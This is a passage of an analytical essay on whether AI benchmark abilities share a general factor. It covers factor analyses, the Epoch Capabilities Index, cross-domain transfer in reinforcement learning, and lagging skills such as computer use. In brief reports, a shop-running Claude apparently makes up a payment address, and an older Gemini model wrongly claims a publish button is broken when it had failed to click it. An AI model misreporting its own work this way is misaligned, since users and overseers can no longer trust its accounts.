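| Zhu (96 configurations, 12 tests) | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns (19 tests) | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The common factor shrinks each time but doesn't disappear. Among models of similar age or size, those that are better at one ability still tend to be better at others. This is stronger evidence for a link between abilities than the raw correlations are.

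How much the factor shrinks is uncertain. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu excluded those with too few scores, which left 421, and only 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The 95% interval for the drop of 14.9 points runs from a rise of 5.3 to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the result missed it. Counting each model only once would have made the drop 24.1 points. Zhu also warns against dismissing the trend as noise, since newer models have better data and training methods and much of their improvement is genuine.

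Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. He bases this on separate analyses of four periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
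| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last figure in the fall from 92% to 64% is based on only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were meaningless. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be used with so few models, and no second component passed it in any of the analyses where it could be used. Between the two middle periods, compared on five benchmarks with seven models in each period, the first component's share fell less, from 92% to 77%.

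Saturated benchmarks could also explain a fall in correlations because, as Krakauer notes, they lose the variance that factor analysis needs. If every new model scores between 90 and 95 on a test, chance and faulty questions account for more of the remaining differences, and the test's correlations with other tests go down even if the abilities themselves are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also thinks that some abilities trade off against each other. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. If all the tests correlate equally, removing it means subtracting each model's own average from its standardised scores. The remainders for each model must add up to zero, so a score above the model's average on one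 test requires lower scores elsewhere. With K tests, every remaining correlation would be −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, so an average of −0.24 is what we would expect without any special trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative, and the tests do seem to fall into groups. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, while school mathematics and PhD-level science had a correlation of −0.80.

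### Predicting a hidden benchmark

How well other scores predict a weak ability matters more for forecasting it than the number of factors does. Zhu tested how well other scores predict four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks that use software. After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis still supported only one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

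For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either the plain average of the eleven standardised scores or three factors extracted from them. The average did well, accounting for 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, but the three factors did slightly better, at 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

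So a single index misses something, even though the structural test found only one factor. Zhu explains that with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from random data, whereas even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear if it is consistent. Three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better, so the advantage was not specific to economic tasks. The gain appeared with linear prediction rules, which fitted best, but reversed with rules based on decision trees.

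The improvement is small in practice. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error falls from about 7.1 points to 6.5. It matters more to a forecaster that a simple average of scores on other tests typically predicts the score to within about 7 points.

Zhu got this good result on a much easier problem than forecasting future progress, though. Zhu fitted each prediction rule on four-fifths of the configurations, using their actual scores on the hidden benchmark, and then predicted the scores of the remaining fifth. The predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks. So the test shows that we can estimate how a model will do on an office task if we know its scores on related tasks and how dozens of similar models did on that office task. A forecaster who expects progress in mathematics to fix weaknesses in bookkeeping has to predict scores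 that no model has reached yet.

### One number for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts the idea of a common level to practical use. Ho and colleagues developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in the index at 41. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

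$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(C-D)}}$$

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. The method estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, using only the scores. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, it can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

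The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's capability minus this difficulty (C − D) is 4.6, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.966. Since e<sup>−0.966</sup> is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/1.38, or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is 59%. Epoch AI gives predictions for both tests at three levels of capability.

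| | ECI 140 | ECI 145 | ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 48% | 72% |
| WeirdML | 39% | 49% | 59% |

The formula assumes that one number captures everything about a model's capability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would work. It works fairly well for comparing the overall strength of models tested on different benchmarks. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

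The formula is less helpful for forecasting a particular weakness. Estimating a benchmark's difficulty and slope requires scores from the steep part of the curve. When all models score near zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit almost equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts for them too pessimistic. They also suggest that extending an individual benchmark's own trend may be a better way to forecast scores on it.

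### A perfect correlation with a widening gap

Suppose that five successive models score as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Ability B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| A minus B | 45 | 54 | 63 | 72 | 81 |

The correlation between A and B is 1, so a model's score on A is enough to predict its score on B without error. The first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Even so, the gap between the two scores grows from 45 points to 81. If the pattern continues, B will be at 10 when A reaches 100.

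This happens because standardising removes information a forecaster needs. Scores on A average 70, with a standard deviation of about 14, and scores on B average 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Once standardised, the two rows are identical. A correlation shows whether scores move together, but not how high they are, how fast they rise or how far they are from the human level. To say when B will reach 80, a forecaster needs B's current score and the number of points B gains for each point on A, here a tenth of a point.

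In the earlier notation, the critic's claim that b is close to zero and the defender's claim that A and B move together can both be true. If a is 1, b is 0.1 and no factors are specific to either ability, A and B are perfectly correlated, but B improves very little as A improves. A high correlation is therefore evidence that A and B are related, but not that B will catch up.

The same thing happens on the ECI scale, even if its formula is exactly right and one number determines every score. As ECI goes from 150 to 160 to 170, the expected score on a hypothetical hard benchmark with a difficulty of 190 and a slope of 0.08 goes from 4% to 8% to 17%, while the expected score on ARC-AGI goes from 72% to 96% to 99%. A model that is better at one is always better at the other, so the rank correlation is 1, but the gap between the two scores widens until ARC-AGI is nearly saturated. So even if there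 is a single level of intelligence and it keeps rising, a system can remain far behind people on some tasks for a long time.

A real model can score very differently on two tests of the same subject. A version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025, which Epoch AI lists with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. Scores on the two tests correlate well across models, but the first score does not show that the model was good at research mathematics.

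Charts that show separate lines for different subjects are also easy to misread. Epoch AI publishes versions of its index, the ECI, for mathematics and for software engineering. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does better at mathematics than at other things. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Two lines rising together are therefore not evidence that the two abilities have improved equally fast, because the chart would look much the same if one ability had barely improved.

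### The tests that are not in the table

A factor analysis covers only the benchmarks that researchers choose to include. Suppose a researcher has ten text-based tests that all correlate with one another at 0.8, and adds an image test that correlates with none of them. The first component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, which is 75% of the total variance of 11. Haznitrama and colleagues reported the same percentage for their factor. A general factor of this size can therefore exist even when one of the tested abilities is unrelated to the rest.

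Parallel analysis wouldn't reveal the weakness on the image test either, because that test forms its own component with a variance of exactly 1, and the second component of a random table usually has a larger variance. A factor shows up only if several tests share it, so ten weaknesses, each measured by one test and unrelated to anything else, would look like noise.

Haznitrama and colleagues may have found such a case. Besides the factor analysis, they tested ten models on puzzles adapted from three psychological tests. One test used visual patterns with a missing piece, on which people average about 81%. Models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, while their average over all three tests had a correlation of 0.86. The 0.09 figure comes from at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some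 of those models are also more than a year old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that scores on every new test will correlate with scores on the old ones.

Image tests are often missing from the larger studies. Zhu left out the only benchmark on the leaderboard that combined images with text, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. That was a reasonable choice, but the figure of 79.4% therefore describes text-based abilities and has little bearing on weaknesses such as the one with pathology images.

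Krakauer had scores for only 42% of the combinations of model and benchmark, because old models were never tested on newer benchmarks and developers no longer report scores on the old ones. For its analysis of 2025, Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar known scores also have similar unknown ones, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick flattering ones, and tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

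These calculations can't include the most severe weaknesses. For example, every model scored zero on the laundry task in November's robot test. Calculating a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which is zero when all the scores are the same. The correlation between doing laundry and proving theorems is therefore undefined rather than low, and will remain so until at least one model scores above zero on the laundry task.

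As a better test, Epoch AI proposes checking whether an unusual ability that developers have not trained for follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual. Without such a test, researchers have only the scores, which would look much the same whether one underlying ability drives them or developers train each ability separately. To tell these apart, researchers have to train a model on one task and measure how its scores on other tasks change.

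## Does training one ability improve the others?

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. A weakness that nobody works on should still shrink as models get better at other things if transfer is strong, but it will stay until someone trains for it if transfer is weak.

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's "Claudiness" analysis, describes two worlds in which scores on different benchmarks would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work at once.

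In the notation used earlier, gains in the deep world come through g, on which every ability depends heavily, while in the contingent world developers add points to each s separately. Suppose that no developer cares about reading old handwriting. The next model will still read it better than the last one did in the deep world, but not in the contingent world.

AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo could only play Go, but early language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham sees no limit in principle to training models on everything. In the contingent world, though, developers would have to pay for every improvement, so broad progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

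### How practice on one task changes another

Most experiments on transfer use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the commonest version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 or 0. A program then calculates an "advantage" for each answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

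If two answers out of eight are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes the worst weaknesses hard to train away directly. For an Epoch AI report, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time before training on it began. Below that rate, a developer needs easier versions of the task, examples for the model to imitate, or improvement that carries over from training on other tasks.

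Transfer can happen because all tasks share the same parameters. Let J be the model's expected reward on a task, and let the gradient ∇J be the list of adjustments to the parameters that raises J fastest. A small training step of size η on task A changes the expected reward on task B by approximately

$$\Delta J_B \approx \eta \, \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_B$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for A is (3, 1). If the gradient for B is (1, 2), the sum is 5 and training on A helps B. If it is (−1, 3), the sum is 0 and B doesn't change. If it is (−2, 1), the sum is −5 and B gets worse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses the geometry of such gradients to choose which domain a model should train on next. It finds that the benefit to other domains varies sharply with the training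 domain.

### Gains, losses and flat lines

The usual experiment is to train copies of one model on different domains and then test each copy on all of them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, using 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version on mathematics, code and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter version on automatically generated tasks.

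Three studies used newer Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) added instruction following and software tool use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) included general knowledge and database queries.

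Changes in the table are in percentage points. The fourth column shows how much the model gained from training on the tested domain itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change | Change from direct training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other domains | Mathematics, code, science | Clear gains | Clear gains | Cheng and colleagues |
| Other domains | Logic, simulation, tables | Little change | Clear gains | Cheng and colleagues |
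| Logic | Mathematics | +24.2 | +25.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Code | Mathematics | −3.3 | +25.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | Mathematics | +5.6 | +21.6 | *To Mix or To Merge* |
| Database queries | Mathematics | −4.0 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| Algorithms | Algebra | +29.1 | – | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | −3.2 | +6.5 | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | +3.7 | +9.1 | *To Mix or To Merge* |
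| Mathematics | Science | +9.0 | +27.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Science | +15.8 | +11.1 | *To Mix or To Merge* |
| Mathematics | General knowledge | +25.9 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | +13.4 | +52.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | +3.8 | +26.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Logic | +9.0 | +76.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | −2.3 | – | Stojanovski and colleagues |
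| Mathematics | Instruction following | +1.1 | +11.5 | *To Mix or To Merge* |
| Mathematics | Tool use | +0.3 | +9.1 | *To Mix or To Merge* |

Most of the changes in other abilities are positive, so the abilities of these models are not entirely independent. But transfer is very uneven and often goes in only one direction. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on logic problems produced 94% of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics did, while training on mathematics produced only 12% of the available gain in logic. Correlations can't show this difference, because the correlation between two abilities is the same in both directions.

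Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics already has knowledge that almost any later training can draw out, but it has to learn unfamiliar kinds of puzzle from scratch. Training in other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and coding tests, but helped much less with competition mathematics and harder coding problems. If the pretraining explanation is right, transfer is weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where a forecaster would most like to rely on it.

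Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern. In their experiments, mathematics was the best domain to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other domains. Training on only one of the other three domains raised the mathematics score, by 4.1 points. Perhaps the newer model had less untapped mathematical ability. Each figure they report is the difference between the trained model's guaranteed minimum score and the original model's score, so a gain of 25.9 is conservative, and a change of −4.0 doesn't prove that the model got worse.

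Tool use is the clearest case of an ability that barely improved when models were trained on something else. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on mathematics raised the model's score on a 2024 competition from 56.0% to 77.7%, while its tool-use score went from 50.05% to 50.32%. Training on code, science or instruction following also changed the tool-use score by less than one point. Training on tool use itself raised it to 59.14%. According to the paper, mathematics training helped so little because solving mathematics problems gives the model no practice at calling tools or continuing a task over several exchanges.

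Training on all five domains together raised tool use a little further, to 60.74%, and merging separately trained copies raised it to 61.37%. So the other skills may have helped with tool use, but only once the model had also practised using tools. Neither of Burnham's worlds quite fits this result, which suggests that progress elsewhere could make a weakness easier to fix without fixing it.

### Skill or answer format?

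A model can fail a test because it can't produce the right answer or because it gives the right answer in a form the scoring program can't read. Training of any kind can fix the second problem, and the higher score then looks as if training one ability had improved another.

This probably explains part of the gain in puzzles that Li and colleagues found after mathematics training. On one of their two puzzle tests, the untrained model scored 0.27%. Training on mathematics, code or puzzles raised its score to between 18% and 35%, which suggests that all three taught it something basic about answering. A version of the model that could already follow instructions started at 31.5% on that test, and mathematics training reduced its score to 24.6%. Its score on the other puzzle test rose from 10.1% to 26.9%, so there may also be some genuine transfer.

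The loss in coding is just as hard to interpret. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test but fell from 65% to 39% on another. Li and colleagues also varied the standard text surrounding each question for a single model trained on puzzles, and its score on the second coding test was 3%, 52% or 64%, depending on the text.

The evidence on science has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues tested their model on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 10.7% before mathematics training and 19.6% afterwards. Because both scores are below chance, the gain is weak evidence that the model learned any science.

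Another reason mathematics is an unreliable indicator is that scores can rise after training that teaches little or no mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics after training with random rewards, or on just one example. A higher score after training on puzzles therefore doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from them.

Some transfer still appears in studies with better controls. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained small models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on ordinary school problems. Before this training, the model already presented its answers in the correct form. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 83% to 88%, while training it to imitate examples left it at 82%. The gain looks like a real improvement in reasoning, but it shows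 transfer only between two kinds of mathematics. *To Mix or To Merge* also started from a model that had already learned how to answer, in this case from 14 million examples, and still found that training in mathematics, code and science helped performance in the other subjects.

### When one ability improves at another's expense

Training one ability can also damage another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science until it scored 38.3%, then trained it on mathematics, which cut its science score to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, the science score reached 40.8%. The choice of problems within a domain can also matter. Cheng and colleagues compared training on a full range of mathematics problems with training on mostly hard ones. Training on mostly hard problems led to a higher score on competition mathematics (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower score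 on a simple coding test (73.1% versus 82.3%).

Training on a mixture of domains usually prevents the worst of this damage. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six domains at once did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Developers can therefore often avoid damaging the abilities they measure and include in the mixture, but this doesn't protect abilities they neither test nor train.

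These experiments mostly concern tasks with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also tested open-ended tasks, which need a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But models trained with an automatic check soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, whatever requests they practised on. If frontier models behave the same way, training them on automatically checked mathematics will do little to improve their essays.

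### From small models to the frontier

All of this evidence comes from small models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. The most expensive run in *To Mix or To Merge* used about 10,000 hours of processor time, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars at a few dollars an hour. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. Training on that scale may produce much more transfer, or transfer between domains that don't help each other in small models. Cheng and colleagues found a very similar pattern in their 32-billion-parameter model and their smaller one, but both are far from the frontier.

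Most of the experiments also used a single family of models, and the results may not hold for others. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models on generated mathematics problems. On an established mathematics benchmark, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model gained 1.1. The researchers do not know exactly what the models' pretraining data contained, so the idea that familiarity explains transfer remains a hypothesis.

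Tests of frontier models on unfamiliar tasks provide more indirect evidence. In an interview in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation discussed why models were then doing so badly on ARC-AGI-3, his foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. He said developers had trained them extremely heavily for coding, so they did poorly on anything outside their training. Some mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and didn't correct the mistake. His explanation seems to fit the contingent world, but GPT-6.2 Astra now scores at least 70% on the benchmark.

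Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game in which players explore a wilderness. A model plays ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two games. Early models scored well below an expert and barely improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra's average score is higher than the median participant's in Epoch AI's human trial. The published score comes from games played after Epoch AI banned a card that let Astra skip much of the planning. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two.

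Probably no developer trained its models specifically to play Earthborne Rangers, so their improvement at it is some of the best evidence for the deep world. But this isn't a controlled experiment. Developers may have trained these models on many other games, or on long tasks that require planning and note-taking. The improvement could then come from practice on dozens of similar games, and it would be weak evidence about abilities that aren't closely related to anything in the training data.

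### What developers pay for

Developers buy many training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model can practise. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, with tasks such as building a pivot table from raw data. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

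Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was one of the main areas of growth for training environments. This would be an odd way to spend money if training one ability improved the others, because developers could improve office skills by training on mathematics problems, which are cheap to produce and easy to check. One founder of a company that builds environments told them that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. That agrees with the flat tool-use scores, though founders in this business profit when developers believe that each domain needs its own environments.

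Epoch AI treats this spending as stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claudiness pattern, but Burnham points out that it is also compatible with excellent transfer. Training on a thousand office tasks might improve a model at other kinds of work too, which would make the tasks better value for money. Competition also gives developers a reason to pay for direct training even if transfer would eventually produce the same ability, since a company that can sell a reliable bookkeeping assistant this year won't want to wait two years.

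A task also costs little compared with the computation used to train on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. At that rate, it makes sense to pay a few hundred dollars more for a more relevant task, even if the task improves the result only slightly. The purchases therefore show that developers expect direct training to be worth its price. To learn how much that training improves other abilities, an outsider would need to know how a model's scores on unrelated tasks changed after it trained in a new environment.

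### Looking for an ability that nobody trained

Burnham proposes testing whether scores on an unusual task rise with general capability, which outsiders could do as long as no model had seen the questions. In the deep world, scores on the task should rise with models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while in the contingent world they should stay roughly flat.

Writing new questions is easy, but finding an ability that a model has had little training in is much harder. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has 100 program-generated positions that appear in no other source. But chess is all over the internet, so a model could have trained on years' worth of relevant material without having seen any of the positions.

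One response is to invent new tasks. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent games and write their code, then trained other programs to play them. They can generate more games at any time, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. But because a language model wrote the rules, the games may resemble ones that other language models know well.

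Another response is secrecy. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* doesn't name its game or publish any prompts, example positions or transcripts. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but outside readers can't judge how unusual the game is, which they need to know to interpret the results.

Burnham also worries that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would contain too many failures. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* gives an example of how easily someone can find a test that models fail. During a staff retreat, the team laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to choose their tasks before seeing any scores and publish all the results.

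Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the chess puzzles, the board game and the mystery game among the 59 benchmarks that now determine ECI, so comparing any of them with ECI partly compares that benchmark with itself. With so many benchmarks this effect is probably small, and researchers can remove it by recalculating ECI without the benchmark they are comparing.

Even a well-built test could give a misleading result, because newer models have higher ECI scores but have also trained on a wider range of tasks, and a rising score on the unusual task could reflect either. A developer could separate the two by leaving a domain out of training and measuring how much the model's ability in it still improved. Outsiders can only keep looking for unusual tasks, and each one is useful only briefly, because developers can commission similar training tasks as soon as they learn what it measures.

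## Why do some abilities lag behind others?

Models usually improve more at a task when trained on it than when trained on something else, so abilities that developers can't train directly tend to fall behind. Toner expects this lag to last in four kinds of work: work whose results are hard to check, work that depends on unwritten context, work in which someone is trying to make the AI fail, and physical work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds tasks that a model can't easily practise thousands of times.

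### Results that are hard to check

Toner gives planning a child's summer as an example of a task that doesn't suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A parent has to compare week-long camps with sleepaway camps, read the reviews and find out where the child's friends are going. This isn't intellectually demanding, but a program that scores the plan is hard to write. Business strategy is even harder to score, because the results may take years to appear.

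Developers can make a vague task partly checkable by splitting it into pieces that a program can verify. For example, a program can check that a child's summer plan covers every week, stays within the budget and never sends the child to two places at once. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and everyday tasks on a computer, uses an average of 27 such checkpoints per task. Ordinary code does most of the scoring, and a language model's judgement contributes only 11.5% of the total. So a lot of office work that looks messy can be checked this way. But a program can't check whether the child will enjoy the summer, and a developer who wants to train for that has to rely on human ratings or a reward model.

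Another possible remedy, on-policy self-distillation, doesn't require a check on the final result. A model works through a long session and picks up information as it goes. The developers then train the original model, which hasn't seen the session, to make the same predictions as the one that has. Dwarkesh likes this method partly because it gives the model feedback on every word instead of one reward at the end. The method works only if the model drew the right lessons from the session.

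### Tasks that are hard to practise

Dwarkesh argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once under identical conditions. Programming is ideal because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Buying something on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand bots going through its checkout. Models need this many attempts because they learn so little from each one. Dwarkesh roughly estimates that they are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training.

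Running a business is even harder to practise. Anthropic once had a version of Claude manage a small shop for its employees, and Toner recounts that it did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, made up a payment address and sold metal cubes at a loss. A developer could simulate such a shop, but it is much harder to simulate the customers, competitors and years of consequences that decide whether a real company succeeds. Elections are harder still, because nobody can rerun one with a single speech changed to see what difference it made.

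Models might one day practise in simulations that they build themselves. Dwarkesh cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each. It does so by playing dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He calls the idea speculative for language models, because an Atari game is far simpler than the world a company operates in.

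### Computer use as a test case

Operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard is a good test of these explanations. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted the form is usually easy, yet Dwarkesh observes that progress has been much slower than in programming and mathematics. He notes that models see less good visual data in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up as much of a model's working space as a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). But he thinks people underrate how hard it is to give models practice. Since real websites block bots, developers have to build copies of Gmail, Slack and other applications, which takes a lot of human labour.

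The pace of progress has depended on the length of the tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, at 22%. The benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, announced corrections to faulty tasks in July 2025, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3%, and LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 72.7%, about level with the human baseline of 72.4% given by gentic.news. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% by June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows 86.0% for the same model in August and 90.2% for the best agent system.

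Going from 22% to 85% in twenty months is not slow, but the lag is much clearer on *OSWorld 2.0*, whose median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the original benchmark but completed only 20.6% of these longer tasks. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, working through an old reimbursement website, tracing the order through email and bank records, and reacting to a message that arrives halfway through and changes the task.

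The longer benchmark has two easily confused scores. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists both scores for several models. The last column can be calculated from the other two because every completed task has a partial score of 100%.

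| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion | Average partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's developers | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-developer | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

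Even the best model in the table left more than half of the tasks unfinished. It passed an average of 62% of the checkpoints on those unfinished tasks, but partial progress is little use to someone who needs an expense claim submitted. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after these tests and may do better.

Some of the improvement comes from changes to the test. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its run of Fable 5.1. An Anthropic table reproduced by Tabbit gives partial scores of 72.9% for the older Fable 5 and 77.9% for Fable 5.1, a like-for-like gain of 5 points. Steel.dev lists an earlier score of 66.1% for Fable 5, which would suggest a gain of 11.8 points if compared with the new model's score.

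These results only partly support Dwarkesh's explanation. *OSWorld 2.0* required 31 custom-built websites, partly because live sites block bots and change their layouts. But even at $300,000 each, a hundred faithful copies of complex products would cost $30 million, a tiny sum next to what the largest developers spend on computation. A shortage of copies can explain why computer use started late, but it can't easily explain why a gap remains once developers have decided to close it.

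The remaining failures also differ from the early ones. Toner describes an older Gemini model that tried to sell T-shirts online and complained that the web shop's publish button was broken, when the model had failed to click on it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that current agents usually control the screen well enough, but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive while they work, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and still found click errors among the main ways they fail. Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7% of those goals.

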